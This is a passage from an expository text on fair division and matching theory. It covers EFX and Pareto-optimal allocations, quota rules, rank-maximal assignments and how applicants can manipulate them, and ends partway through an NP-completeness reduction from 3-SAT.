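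EFX allows the designer to rearrange the sequence. Suppose one agent is still waiting for its first pick while others make their second or third. The others end up with several goods, so by the one-good test the waiting agent doesn't envy them. It prefers its own first pick to anything they take, and they passed over that good, so it can move ahead of their extra turns without changing what anyone gets. In the example, the sequence a3, a3, a1, a2, a2 produces the same allocation as a3, a1, a2, a3, a2. After enough of these moves, every agent picks once in the first round, and only agents whom nobody envies pick again.

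The one-good test works only for strict rankings. Suppose a1 likes g1 and g2 equally and ranks g3 below both. If a1 holds g1 and a2 holds g2 and g3, then a1 envies a2, but removing either of a2's goods ends the envy, so the allocation is EFX even though a2 has two goods. Hosseini, Mammadov and Was (2024) show in *Almost Envy-Freeness under Weakly Lexicographic Preferences* that a fast method can still find an allocation that is EFX and Pareto optimal when rankings contain ties. Their method lets an agent take a good that someone else holds if a chain of replacements leaves nobody worse off. After each pick, it continues with a group of agents whom no outsider would envy even if one member received all the remaining goods. Ties also make it harder to decide whether an envy-free allocation exists. Without ties, an allocation of all the goods is envy-free only if every agent gets its favourite,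 which is easy to check. With ties, the problem is NP-complete, even if each agent sorts the goods into only two classes.

### Adding the three requirements

The two-phase method lets the designer choose who gets the leftovers. Requiring truthfulness, non-bossiness and neutrality leaves only one rule for each order of the agents. Under that rule, the agents each pick one good in turn, and the last agent also takes everything left over.

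The proof starts from the theorem that a Pareto optimal rule with the three properties must be a quota rule that hands out every good. Suppose all agents submit the same ranking, and some agent before the last picks two or more goods. Everyone who picks later envies this agent, because it took better goods than any that remained. It holds more than one good, so the allocation is not EFX. Every agent except the last therefore has a quota of at most one. No agent can have a quota of zero, because EFX gives every agent something when there are at least as many goods as agents. So with m goods and n agents, each agent must pick one good except the last, who picks m − n + 1.

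Identical rankings are enough to rule out all other quotas. The remaining rule is EFX for every profile, including those where rankings differ, because it follows the two-phase method with the last agent making all the picks in the second phase. Hosseini and colleagues show that the same rules remain if the maximin share replaces EFX.

In the five-good example, these rules can produce four of the six allocations that are EFX and Pareto optimal. They can't produce the two that divide g4 and g5 between different agents, though these look more balanced. Dividing the leftovers requires checking that nobody envies either of the agents receiving them, and an agent may have a reason to lie about that.

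Like truthful and non-bossy rules for houses, the remaining rules are also safe against groups that lie together.

### Dropping one property at a time

If a rule may leave goods unassigned, no property on the list is redundant. Without EFX, the executor could use any other quotas that add up to the number of goods, such as letting the first agent pick two.

Without the Pareto optimality requirement, a rule could leave every good unassigned, as in an example from Hosseini and colleagues. Nobody would have anything to envy, and reports would not affect the outcome. A less extreme rule lets each agent pick one good and discards the rest. Both rules require that goods can be left unassigned. For rules that must assign every good, Babaioff and Manaker Morag later proved that the other requirements already imply an efficient quota rule, so Pareto optimality is redundant.

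A rule that need not be truthful can divide the leftover goods when this causes no problem with envy. For example, each agent can first pick one good in a fixed order. If the last agent then envies the second-to-last, the last agent takes everything that remains. Otherwise, these two take turns picking the rest. This rule follows the two-phase method, so it is EFX and Pareto optimal, and it treats all goods alike. It is also non-bossy, because no agent can change another's bundle without changing its own. Each earlier agent makes only one pick, so it can't affect the others without picking a different good. The last two agents divide whatever the earlier ones leave, so any change to one's bundle also changes the other's.

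In the example, if the agents pick in the order a1, a2, a3 and report honestly, a2 gets g2 and g4, and a3 gets g3 and g5. But a3 can falsely rank g2 first and g3 second. When a3's turn comes, a2 has already taken g2, so a3 still picks g3 but now appears to envy a2. The rule therefore gives a3 both leftover goods, g4 and g5, in addition to g3.

Two rules from earlier sections show that the other requirements are necessary. With four goods, the bossy four-agent rule gives each agent exactly one good, so it is EFX. Without neutrality, the designer can use a sequential dictatorship and give the leftovers to whoever picks last.

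### When there are as many goods as agents

With equal numbers of goods and agents, an allocation is EFX if and only if each agent gets exactly one good. EFX requires every agent to get something, so each must get exactly one. Conversely, if everyone has one good, removing an envied agent's only good eliminates the envy.

House allocation assumes that nobody gets two houses. In the several-goods model, requiring EFX leads to the same restriction when there are as many goods as agents. The last agent's quota, m − n + 1, is then one, like everyone else's, and the rule is an ordinary serial dictatorship. With three agents and three goods, for example, 21 quota rules hand out every good, but only the six serial dictatorships are EFX. Svensson's theorem for equal numbers of houses and agents is therefore a special case of the result for several goods.

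In house allocation, only the order of each heir's preferences matters. With more goods than agents, the executor also has to believe that preferences are lexicographic. Suppose three heirs all rank a house first, a car second, and forty smaller items after that. The first heir takes the house, the second takes the car, and the third takes all forty items. If the second heir would rather have the car than the forty items together, the only envy is towards heirs with one good each. If the second heir would rather have the forty items, they envy the third heir, and removing a single item from the third heir's share makes little difference.

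### When lesser goods can outweigh a better one

A quota rule can satisfy EFX only if no agent except the last picks more than one good. Pápai's work on quotas showed that, for monotonic preferences in general, such a rule can be Pareto optimal only if no agent except the first picks more than one. No quota rule can therefore meet both conditions when there are more goods than agents.

The conflict arises with only two heirs and three goods, even when values are additive. As earlier examples showed, EFX can fail if the first heir picks two goods, and Pareto optimality can fail if the second heir picks two. Giving everything to one heir is Pareto optimal but not EFX, so no rule has all five properties.

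The conflict remains even without the requirements on truthfulness, bossiness and neutrality. Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, recall an example by Plaut and Roughgarden in which two agents, a1 and a2, both value g1 at 2. Only a1 values g2, and only a2 values g3, each at 1. If a1 gets g1 and g2, a2 still envies a1 after g2 is removed. To satisfy EFX, one agent must get g1 and the other must get g2 and g3. The agent with g2 and g3 then holds a good that is worthless to them but valuable to the other agent.

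The example depends on agents who place no value on some goods, which may seem unrealistic. Mahabadi and colleagues found another, with four agents and eight goods, where everyone places a positive value on every good. Two large goods are worth 6 or 7 to each agent, and the other six are worth between 1 and 3. Here, EFX requires that whoever gets a large good gets nothing else. In one EFX allocation, the agents value their bundles at 7, 7, 8 and 6. The second agent holds a large good but would prefer three small ones worth 8 in total. A series of trades can give it those three goods without hurting anyone else, but the large good ends up in a bundle with a small one. The fourth agent values that large good alone at 7 and its own bundle at 6, so the new allocation is not EFX. The same kind of trade is possible for every EFX allocation in the example.

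Relaxing EFX slightly does not avoid the conflict either. An allocation is *α-EFX* if every agent values its own bundle at least α times as much as any other agent's bundle with any one good removed. For every α above 2/3, there are examples with four agents and nine goods in which no allocation is both α-EFX and Pareto optimal.

### Whether EFX allocations always exist

For more general preferences, even EFX alone can be impossible. Researchers proposed EFX in 2016 and wondered for about a decade whether an EFX allocation of all the goods always exists, according to Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026). *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three agents and eight goods.

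The goods are two copies each of A, B and C, plus single goods x and y. Agent a1 has a special interest in A, a2 in B, and a3 in C. Apart from this, their preferences are the same. A single good is worth 1, and a1 values pairs as follows:

| Pair | Value to a1 |
|---|---|
| A and y | 6 |
| B and C | 5 |
| A and x | 4 |
| B or C, with y | 3 |
| A, with B or C | 2 |
| any other pair | 1 |

Suppose first that a larger bundle is worth only as much as the best pair in it. Then only one allocation is EFX, up to relabelling the agents and their special goods in the same way. Agent a1 gets A and y; a2 gets B, x and both copies of C; and a3 gets A and B.

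The construction then raises the value of some triples to rule out this allocation. Any bundle that contains B, C and x is now worth 7 to a1, and the corresponding triples are also worth 7 to the other agents. Removing one copy of C from a2's bundle leaves such a triple, which a1 prefers to its own bundle, worth 6.

Raising these values does not make any other allocation EFX. Every special triple contains x, so only one agent can have one. Suppose a1 does. Then EFX requires a2 to hold A and C and a3 to hold A and B, bundles worth 5 to their owners. Only y remains, and adding it to any of the three bundles creates a pair worth 6 to a2 or a3 in someone else's bundle. Removing another good from that bundle leaves the pair intact, so the agent who values the pair at 6 is still envious.

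Akrami and colleagues found their first counterexample with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy many logical conditions. The counterexample was hard to check by hand because it consisted of three rankings of all 256 bundles. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) then gave one in which the agents' preferences differ only in the names of the goods. It also showed that EFX can fail for *submodular* preferences, where a good adds no more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one, so the failure doesn't depend on goods that become more valuable in combination.

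With three agents, EFX can fail only if there are at least eight goods. The counterexample extends to any larger number of agents, n, if there are at least n + 5 goods. For any monotonic preferences, EFX can be satisfied by leaving at most n − 2 goods unassigned, which means at most one good when there are three agents.

If the executor must hand out everything, an approximation may still be possible. Researchers have established these limits on α:

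| Preferences | α that is always possible | α that is sometimes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 1 | none |
| Additive | about 0.648 | none known |
| Submodular | 0.5 | above about 0.957 |
| Subadditive | 0.5 | above about 0.891 |
| All monotonic | none above 0 | any above 0 |

Preferences are *subadditive* if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. The figure for additive values comes from *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (HV, 2026), which improved the previous guarantee of about 0.618. HV developed the proof with the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra and checked the existence theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Other work proves a guarantee of 2/3 for up to eight agents.

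None of the counterexamples has additive values. With additive values, EFX allocations always exist for three agents, and for any number of agents who have at most three different sets of values between them. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, November 30, 2026) helps explain the three-agent case. In that paper, two agents are *compatible* if they never disagree completely about two ways of splitting the same goods in two. They disagree completely if one prefers each part of the first split to each part of the second, and the other prefers the reverse. EFX allocations exist for three agents whenever two of them are compatible, whatever monotonic preferences the third has. Every pair in a three-agent counterexample must therefore disagree completely about some two splits. Agents with additive values are always compatible, because each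 agent gives both splits the same total value.

An EFX allocation does not always exist for chores, which are items that agents would rather avoid. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) gives counterexamples with additive costs for every number of agents from four upwards. This is only weak evidence about goods, because stronger results sometimes hold for goods than for chores. When each item can have only one of two values, for example, an allocation that is both EFX and Pareto optimal always exists for goods but not always for chores. Whether an EFX allocation of goods always exists for four or more agents with additive values was still open at the end of November 2026. For four agents, researchers have proved that one exists with up to nine goods, so the smallest open case has ten.

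## Finding rank-maximal assignments, and why no rule that always does so is truthful

A serial dictatorship leaves no mutually beneficial trades, but it isn't designed to maximize the number of people who get their first choice. In the three-agent profile, a1 and a2 rank the houses g1, g2, g3, and a3 ranks them g2, g3, g1. Letting the agents choose in the order a1, a2, a3 gives the signature (1, 2, 0), but the best signature is (2, 0, 1).

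Every profile has a rank-maximal assignment, because there are finitely many assignments and so at least one has the best signature. A computer can find one quickly, but an office that always chooses one gives some applicants a reason to lie about their preferences.

### Building the assignment rank by rank

An office could grant as many first choices as possible, then as many second choices to the agents who still have no house, and so on. This method can fail because several assignments may grant the same number of first choices, and some of them leave better houses for the remaining agents. Suppose a2 ranks the houses g1, g3, g2 instead. If the office gives g1 to a2 and g2 to a3, then a1 gets g3, its third choice. If it gives g1 to a1 and g2 to a3, then a2 gets g3, its second choice.

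Irving, Kavitha and colleagues (2006), in *Rank-Maximal Matchings*, found a method that can revise such decisions later. It treats each possible pair of an agent and a house as a link, whose rank is the position of the house in the agent's ranking. A *matching* is a set of links that uses no agent and no house twice, and a *maximum matching* has as many links as possible. The method starts with a maximum matching of the rank-one links, which grants as many first choices as possible. It then repeats three steps for each later rank:

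1. Sort the agents and houses into those that belong to every maximum matching of the current links and those that some maximum matching leaves out.
2. Delete all links of later ranks from the agents and houses that belong to every maximum matching. Delete any current links that no maximum matching uses.
3. Add the surviving links of the next rank and enlarge the matching as far as possible.

To sort the agents and houses, the method starts from each unmatched one and follows paths whose links are alternately outside and inside the matching. An agent or house is *even* if such a path reaches it in an even number of steps, *odd* if one reaches it in an odd number, and *unreachable* if none does. For each even agent or house, some maximum matching leaves it out, because switching the links along the path matches the starting point and unmatches the end point. Every maximum matching includes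 all the odd and unreachable ones. All maximum matchings give the same three groups, so the method can use any of them.

These paths are also used to enlarge the matching. If one connects an unmatched agent to an unmatched house, switching which of its links are in the matching adds a pair. Agents along the path may change houses, but those already matched stay matched.

On the three-agent profile, the rank-one links join a1 and a2 to g1, and a3 to g2. Suppose the first matching gives g1 to a1 and g2 to a3. Then a2 and g3 are unmatched and therefore even. A path from a2 reaches g1, which is odd, and then a1, which is even. No path reaches a3 or g2. The method deletes all later links of g1, g2 and a3, which leaves no second-choice links. At rank three it adds the links from a1 and a2 to g3, and a2 gets g3.

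Without the deletions, the method would have found a path from a2 to g2 to a3 to g3. Switching the links on this path would have given everyone a house by the second round, but only one agent would have received their first choice, instead of two. In the variation where a2 ranks g3 second, the link from a2 to g3 is not deleted. If a2 initially holds g1, the method finds a path from a1 through g1 and a2 to g3. It then gives g1 to a1 and moves a2 to g3, which corrects the simple method's mistake.

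The deletions are safe because every rank-maximal assignment, restricted to the ranks considered so far, is a maximum matching of the current links and so never uses a deleted link. The deletions also preserve the number of choices granted at each earlier rank. Odd and unreachable agents and houses stay matched as the matching grows, and their only remaining links are of earlier ranks. So when the method adds the next rank, a maximum matching grants as many choices at that rank as any rank-maximal assignment does.

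The running time is at most proportional to m times the smaller of n + C and C√n, where n is the number of agents and houses together, m is the total length of the rankings, and C is the worst rank anyone receives. With 1,000 agents who each rank 1,000 houses, and nobody getting worse than a tenth choice, this comes to about 450 million basic steps, apart from a constant factor. Checking every possible assignment would take far longer, since the number of assignments has more than 2,500 digits.

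An office can instead give each link a weight that falls steeply with its rank and find the matching with the largest total weight. With three agents and three houses, n is 6, and weights of 36, 6 and 1 are steep enough. The signature (2, 0, 1) scores 73, and (1, 2, 0) scores 48. In the larger example, the biggest weight would have nearly 3,300 digits, which slows the calculation and takes up memory. But the weights are easier to adapt. An office could use them to house as many people as possible before counting first choices, or to minimize last choices first. Irving and colleagues did not know whether their method could do either.

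*Rank-maximal matchings – structure and algorithms* shows how to efficiently find every agent–house pair that occurs in some rank-maximal assignment. An office can therefore tell an applicant whether any rank-maximal assignment would have given them a particular room.

### Why the rule cannot be truthful

When each agent gets one house, any rule that always chooses a rank-maximal assignment must, on the three-agent profile, give g2 to a3 and g3 to either a1 or a2. Suppose a2 gets g3. The argument is the same if a1 gets it, because a1 and a2 have the same ranking.

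Now a2 reports g2, g1, g3. At most two agents can get their reported favourites, since a2 and a3 both rank g2 first. Agent a1 must therefore get g1, and either a2 or a3 must get g2. If a3 gets g2, a2 gets g3, its reported third choice, and the signature is (2, 0, 1). If a2 gets g2, a3 gets g3, its second choice, and the signature is (2, 1, 0). The second signature is better, so the rule must give g2 to a2, which gets its true second choice instead of its last.

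The example extends to more agents if each newcomer has a favourite house of its own, which the original three agents rank below g1, g2 and g3. The largest possible number of first choices is then one less than the number of agents, both before and after the lie. A rank-maximal assignment must therefore give every newcomer its favourite, leaving g1, g2 and g3 for the original three as before.

The proof does not assume neutrality or non-bossiness, so the result also holds for rules without these properties. The conflict first arises with three agents. With two, a serial dictatorship is always rank-maximal, because the second agent to pick gets its first choice unless both agents rank the same house first, in which case it gets its second.

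After a2's lie, a1, a2 and a3 hold g1, g2 and g3 respectively, as under a serial dictatorship with the order a1, a2, a3. By their true rankings, the signature is (1, 2, 0). The office adopted the rule to give a second agent its first choice, but a2's lie has taken that choice from a3, who was honest.

### Several goods each

If agents can receive any number of goods, the office can assign each good separately, without searching for a matching. If another agent ranks a good higher than its owner does, moving it to that agent improves the signature. An allocation is therefore rank-maximal exactly when every good belongs to an agent who ranks it at least as high as anyone else does.

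An office can find and check a rank-maximal allocation by comparing the agents' ranks for one good at a time. In the previous section's five-good example, a3 must get g3 and g5, while g1, g2 and g4 can each go to a1 or a2, so there are eight rank-maximal allocations. All have the signature (2, 2, 0, 1, 0).

The three-agent profile shows why a rank-maximal rule cannot be truthful. Under truthful reports, a3 gets g2 and g3, and one of a1 and a2 gets nothing. Hosseini and colleagues point out that this agent, who has nothing to lose, can falsely report g3 as its favourite. The rule must then give g3 to that agent, because a3 ranks it only second.

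Agents who would already get something can also gain by lying, even when there are only two agents. Suppose a1 ranks the goods g1, g2, g3, and a2 ranks them g2, g3, g1. If both are honest, a1 gets g1 and a2 gets the other two. If a1 instead reports g3, g1, g2, it gets g3 as its reported favourite and keeps g1, because a2 ranks g1 last. The two agents never give the same good the same rank, before or after the lie, so changing the tie-breaking rule would not prevent it.

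### How an informed applicant can lie

When each agent gets one house, a2 must know something about the other rankings to find a good lie. In *Manipulation Strategies for the Rank-Maximal Matching Problem*, Ghosal and Paluch (2017) study what a single liar can achieve if everyone else's report is fixed and the office may choose any rank-maximal assignment.

Their simplest strategy, "best nonfirst", requires knowing only the other agents' favourites. With strict rankings, the liar reports as its favourite the house it likes best among those that nobody else ranks first. The liar is certain to get this house, because assigning it to the liar adds a first choice without taking one from anyone else. An honest agent who misses its favourite could not have got a better house than this one, since every house that someone else ranks first goes to an agent who ranks it first.

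For example, add a fourth agent with the same ranking as a1 and a2, and a fourth house that everyone ranks last. If everyone is honest, a1, a2 and a4 get g1, g3 and g4 in some order. If a4 reports g3 as its favourite, it avoids g4 but gives up its chance of g1.

On the original three-agent profile, this strategy guarantees a2 only g3. The "min max" strategy, which requires the others' full rankings, finds the list that gives the liar the best worst-case result. For a2, that list is g2, g1, g3. The order below g2 matters, because if a2 reported g2, g3, g1, its list would match a3's and the office could give g2 to either. Since a1 is certain to get g1, a2 can rank g1 second to push g3 down to third place on its own list.

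The algorithm tries the houses that other agents rank first, starting with the one the liar likes best. For each, it tries to fill the rest of the liar's list in a way that guarantees that house. Ghosal and Paluch prove that no list can guarantee the liar a house at least as good as the resulting one and also offer a chance of a better one. In one of their examples, an applicant who reports honestly always gets its fourth choice. The "best nonfirst" strategy guarantees its third choice, and a different lie guarantees its first.

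A third strategy, "improve best", gives the liar some chance of its favourite. Agent a3 could use it after a2 has lied. If a3 reports honestly, it is certain to get g3, and it loses g2 only because it ranked g3 second. If it moves g3 to the bottom of its list, its report matches a2's, so the office can give g2 to either of them, and a3 still gets g3 at worst.

These strategies assume better information than most applicants have, but "best nonfirst" requires little. If a housing office published the number of first-choice requests for each room, applicants would have nearly everything they need to use it.

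### Minimizing the average rank

An office might prefer a less extreme standard than rank-maximality, such as a *rank-minimizing* rule, which minimizes the total rank of the houses that agents receive. Troyan (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, notes that school districts in New York City and San Francisco publish rank statistics as a measure of success. Teach For America, which places teachers in schools, uses the distribution of ranks to choose its assignment.

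On the three-agent profile, (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0) both have a total of 5, so all four Pareto optimal assignments are rank-minimizing. Whichever the rule chooses, someone can gain by lying. If a1 or a2 gets g3, that agent can report g2, g1, g3 as before, and the only assignment with a total of 4 then gives it g2. If a3 gets g3, it can make the same report. All three agents then rank g3 last, and every assignment with the smallest total gives g2 to a3.

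Troyan cites a more general result by Featherstone that no truthful rule can always be rank-efficient, the cautious standard from the first section. He argues, however, that applicants may not notice how to manipulate a rank-minimizing rule. A lie is an *obvious manipulation* if, across everything the other applicants might report, its best possible result is better than the best from honesty, or its worst possible result is better than the worst from honesty.

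Troyan proves that the rank-minimizing rule has no obvious manipulations. With n agents and one house each, an honest agent never gets anything worse than its nth choice, because one of its top n houses would then be empty and moving the agent there would reduce the total rank. If the agent lies, everyone else might submit the same false list, and the agent could then get any of the top n houses on that list. At least one of these is no better than its true nth choice, so lying cannot improve the worst case. It cannot improve the best case either, because an honest agent can get its favourite house.

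The same argument applies to rank-maximal assignments. Moving an agent to a better empty house improves the signature, and if everyone submits the same list, every way of handing out its top n houses is rank-maximal. Both proofs assume that any of the tied assignments might be chosen, but some ways of breaking ties can make a lie obvious.

The result distinguishes these rules from the *Boston* rule for school places, under which schools permanently accept first-choice applicants before considering anyone else. That rule is obviously manipulable, and there is plenty of evidence that parents manipulate it. But we learn little from best and worst cases about an applicant who knows which rooms are popular. The lie by a2 is not obvious in Troyan's sense, yet a student who has heard what two friends want could work it out.

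Other evidence is mixed. Troyan cites Nikzad's proof that truthful reporting is best on average if agents consider all rankings by the others equally likely. That assumption fails when everyone knows that some rooms are better. *Strategic manipulation of preferences in the rank minimization mechanism* (2024) finds that rank-minimizing assignments can have much better ranks than random serial dictatorship but are sensitive to false reports. Its tests used simulated markets and a real one in Amsterdam, where false reports could make the overall result worse.

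The problem is more serious if agents can refuse the house they are assigned. Okumura (2024), in *Strategic Analysis of Fair Rank-Minimizing Mechanisms with Agent Refusal Option*, studies a rule that draws one of the rank-minimizing assignments at random. Each agent also ranks an outside option, such as living at home. If agents can refuse, some lies are never worse than honesty and sometimes better, including ones that move the outside option to the bottom of the list and keep the acceptable houses in their true order. No lie has this advantage if agents cannot refuse.

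Suppose a1 would rather live at home than accept any house but g1, so its true ranking is g1, home, g2, g3. Agent a2 ranks g1, g2, g3, home, and a3 ranks g2, g1, g3, home. If everyone is honest, the smallest total rank is 4, and a1 stays at home. If a1 instead ranks home last, keeping a1 at home gives a total of 6. The smallest total is now 5, and two assignments achieve it, one giving a1 g1 and the other giving it g3. So a1 has an even chance of g1, and if it gets g3, it can refuse and live at home as before.

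Such refusals can leave houses empty that other applicants wanted. Okumura cites a figure that about 10% of students withdrew from their New York City high school placements. He proposes a modified rule under which no lie dominates honesty, but some agents may then gain by listing fewer houses than they find acceptable.

### Mixing in a truthful rule

An office could also collect the rankings and then pick a rule at random, usually a truthful one but occasionally a more efficient one. Mennle and Seuken (2013) study such mixtures in *Hybrid Mechanisms*, where β is the probability of using the efficient rule. They measure the incentive to be honest by a number r between 0 and 1. At 1, the mixture is truthful. At lower values, honesty is guaranteed to be best only for agents whose values for different houses are far enough apart, and at 0 no agent has that guarantee.

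A small β causes only a small loss of truthfulness when the office combines random serial dictatorship with the probabilistic serial rule, or with a version of the Boston rule in which agents skip houses that are already taken. But rank-value rules, which choose assignments by the ranks they grant, can reduce r to 0 when even a tiny share of one is added to random serial dictatorship.

The following profile shows how this can happen with a rule that draws a rank-maximal assignment at random:

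| Agent | True ranking |
|---|---|
| a1 | g1, g2, g3, g4 |
| a2 | g1, g4, g2, g3 |
| a3 | g4, g2, g1, g3 |
| a4 | g4, g2, g1, g3 |

If everyone is honest, a1 always gets g3. It is the only agent who doesn't rank g3 last, so giving g3 to anyone else would produce a worse signature. If a1 swaps g3 and g4 in its report, everyone ranks g3 last. Six assignments then tie for the best signature, and a1 gets each of g1, g2 and g3 in two of them.

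This swap makes no difference to a1 under random serial dictatorship. It would matter only if g1 and g2 were gone when a1 picked and g3 and g4 were still available. But every other agent prefers g4 to g2, so nobody takes g2 while g4 remains. The lie therefore does not hurt a1 when the office uses the truthful rule, and it helps a1 when the office uses the other one. So a1 gains by lying, however small β is and whatever values a1 places on the houses.

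Mennle and Seuken identify two conditions that exclude such cases. First, if swapping two neighbouring houses in an agent's ranking changes the agent's chances under the efficient rule, it must also change them under the truthful rule. Second, the swap must not change the agent's chances, under the efficient rule, of getting any house ranked above those two. In the example, the rank-maximal rule violates both conditions.

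### What a majority would choose

Another way to judge rank-maximality is by whether agents would vote for the assignments it selects. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (Brandt, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares assignments in pairs, with each agent voting for the one that gives it the house it prefers. An assignment is *popular* if it never loses such a vote.

On the three-agent profile, the popular assignments are exactly the rank-maximal ones. If a1 has g1, a2 has g2 and a3 has g3, then a2 and a3 would both vote to give g1 to a2, g2 to a3 and g3 to a1. The change would win by two votes to one, even though a1 would fall from its first choice to its last.

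Popular assignments often do not exist. When three agents rank three houses in the same order, any assignment can be changed so that two agents move up one place and the third drops from the top house to the bottom one. Two of the three agents would vote for this change, so no assignment is popular.

Majority votes also do not determine which assignments are rank-maximal. Brandt and colleagues give an example with six agents and two groups of three houses. In one profile, everyone prefers every house in the first group to every house in the second. The other profile reverses the order of the groups but keeps each agent's ranking within each group. Every vote between two assignments has the same result in both profiles, because as many agents move from the first group to the second as move the other way, so reversing the groups changes equal numbers of votes in each direction. But an assignment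 that is rank-maximal in the first profile is not in the second.

Rank-maximality may still have a weaker connection to majority voting. An assignment A is *uncovered* if, for every other assignment B, either A wins or ties a vote against B, or there is a third assignment C such that A wins or ties against C and C wins or ties against B, with at least one of these two votes a win. Brandt and colleagues checked every profile with up to five agents and found that all rank-maximal assignments are uncovered. It is unknown whether this holds for more agents. If it does, that would substantially support rank-maximality, because most of the profiles they examined have only two uncovered assignments. By comparison, they proved that every Pareto optimal assignment, including any result of a serial dictatorship, wins or ties at least half of its votes.

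An assignment with majority support can still leave an agent with a low-ranked choice. In one example with seven agents, it is possible to give everyone one of their top three choices, but both uncovered assignments leave someone with a fourth choice or worse. Brandt and colleagues suggest on this basis that rank-maximal assignments may be preferable to *generous* ones, which put the worst-off agents first. The example could equally be a reason to distrust majority votes here, since they count how many agents gain but not how much each one loses.

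The case for rank-maximality is strongest when the office has good reason to trust the rankings and people value a first choice much more than a second, as a student who needs a room near a laboratory may. If most applicants mainly want to avoid a few bad rooms, (1, 2, 0) is the better result on the three-agent profile, and an office could choose it by minimizing last choices first. That rule is not truthful either. It gives g3 to a3, who can get g2 instead by again reporting g2, g1, g3. Everyone then ranks g3 last, so someone must get their last choice, and minimizing second choices next gives g2 to a3.

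## Testing whether a rank-maximal allocation can be nearly envy-free

An executor who trusts the heirs to report their preferences honestly doesn't need a truthful rule and can look for a rank-maximal allocation. When heirs can receive several goods, such an allocation is easy to find, because each good only has to go to an heir who ranks it at least as high as any other heir does. The result may leave one heir with nothing while another gets most of the estate. But when several heirs tie for ranking a good highest, the executor can choose among them, and the right choices might make the allocation nearly envy-free.

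### The easy case: no envy at all

With lexicographic preferences, an allocation of all the goods is envy-free exactly when every agent gets its favourite. Hosseini and colleagues test whether this is possible by linking each agent to its favourite good and checking whether a matching covers all the agents. Since rankings are strict, each agent has only one link, so such a matching exists exactly when no two agents have the same favourite.

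If the test succeeds, the executor can also make the allocation rank-maximal. The executor gives each favourite to the only agent who ranks it first, as rank-maximality requires anyway. The other goods can go to any agent rank-maximality allows, which creates no envy because every agent already has their favourite.

The corresponding test is much harder with additive values. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) shows that deciding whether an envy-free allocation can also maximize the agents' total value is NP-complete, even for two agents with identical values. Every allocation of all the goods then has the same total value, so the problem is to decide whether the goods can be split into two bundles of equal value, which is the standard NP-complete problem *Partition*. Lexicographic preferences avoid this problem because each good outweighs all the lower-ranked ones together, so two such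 bundles can never be equal in value.

### When every rank-maximal allocation causes too much envy

Heirs often have the same favourite, so the executor may have to settle for EFX or EFk. EFk is simple to check under lexicographic preferences. An agent cares most about the best good in a bundle, so EFk fails exactly when someone else holds more than k goods that the agent ranks above the best good in its own bundle. If an agent has nothing, EFk fails when anyone else holds more than k goods.

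In the three-agent profile, rank-maximality gives a3 both g2 and g3, and either a1 or a2 gets nothing. That agent still envies a3 after one good is removed, so EF1 fails. Hosseini and colleagues extend the profile to k + 2 goods:

- a1 and a2 rank g1, g2, g3, and so on up to g(k+2)
- a3 ranks g2, g3, and so on up to g(k+2), and then g1

Agent a3 ranks every good except g1 one place higher than the others do, so every rank-maximal allocation gives it those k + 1 goods. Only g1 is left for a1 and a2, and whichever of them doesn't get it still envies a3 after any k goods are removed from a3's bundle. So for every k there is a profile in which no rank-maximal allocation is EFk. None of these allocations is EFX either, because EFX implies EF1, which implies EFk for every larger k.

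Some other profiles have allocations that are both rank-maximal and nearly envy-free. In the earlier five-good example, where a1 and a2 rank the goods in numerical order, rank-maximality gives g3 and g5 to a3 and leaves eight ways to divide g1, g2 and g4 between a1 and a2. The two that give one agent g1 and the other g2 and g4 are EFX. The two that give one agent g1 and g4 and the other g2 are EF1 but not EFX. The other four are not even EF1.

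The executor can check eight allocations by hand, but the number of rank-maximal allocations doubles with each good that two agents rank equally high, and exceeds a trillion with forty such goods.

### Why the test for EFX is hard

Hosseini and colleagues proved that deciding whether a profile has an allocation that is both rank-maximal and EFX is NP-complete. They showed that the problem is as hard as any in NP by translating each logical formula into a preference profile that has such an allocation exactly when the formula can be made true.

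Each variable in the formulas is either true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a *clause* is three literals joined by "or", so it is true if at least one of them is. The *3-SAT* problem asks whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. The proof uses a restricted version in which each variable appears in four clauses, twice plain and twice negated. Arash Ahadi and Ali Dehghan showed in *(2/2/3)-SAT problem and its applications in dominating set problems* (2016) that this version is still NP-complete. Four appearances are needed for hardness because a formula of this kind can always be made true if each variable appears only three times.

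The following formula has three variables and four clauses:

- C1: X or Y or Z
- C2: X or not Y or not Z
- C3: not X or Y or not Z
- C4: not X or not Y or Z

The translation creates four agents for each variable. For X, there are two *literal agents*, x+ for "X" and x− for "not X", and two *dummy agents*, d+ and d−. There are also four goods for each variable. S+ and S− are *signature goods*, one for each literal agent, and T and B are *dummy goods*, for "top" and "bottom". Finally, each clause has one *clause good*. A formula with r variables and s clauses therefore becomes a profile with 4r agents and 4r + s goods, or 12 agents and 16 goods in the example. The agents for X have these rankings:

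| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| x+ | S+, C1, C2, then the rest |
| x− | S−, two other signature goods, C3, C4, then the rest |
| d+ | T, S+, B, then the rest |
| d− | T, S−, B, then the rest |

The agents rank "the rest" in a fixed order, with signature goods first, then T goods, clause goods and B goods. The two goods in x−'s second and third places ensure that C3 comes fourth and C4 fifth. In general, a literal agent ranks the good for the jth clause in place j + 1 if its literal appears in that clause, so all three literal agents for a clause give its good the same rank. Every other agent ranks that good lower, because they put it after all the signature goods and T goods.

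These rankings determine most of a rank-maximal allocation:

- S+ goes to x+, and S− goes to x−, because nobody else ranks these goods first.
- T and B go to d+ and d−, who both rank T first and B third. Either agent can get either good, or both.
- Each clause good goes to one of the three literal agents for that clause.

Any allocation that follows these rules for every variable and clause is rank-maximal. In the example, each of the four clause goods has three possible owners, and there are four ways to divide each variable's dummy goods. This gives 81 × 64 = 5,184 rank-maximal allocations.

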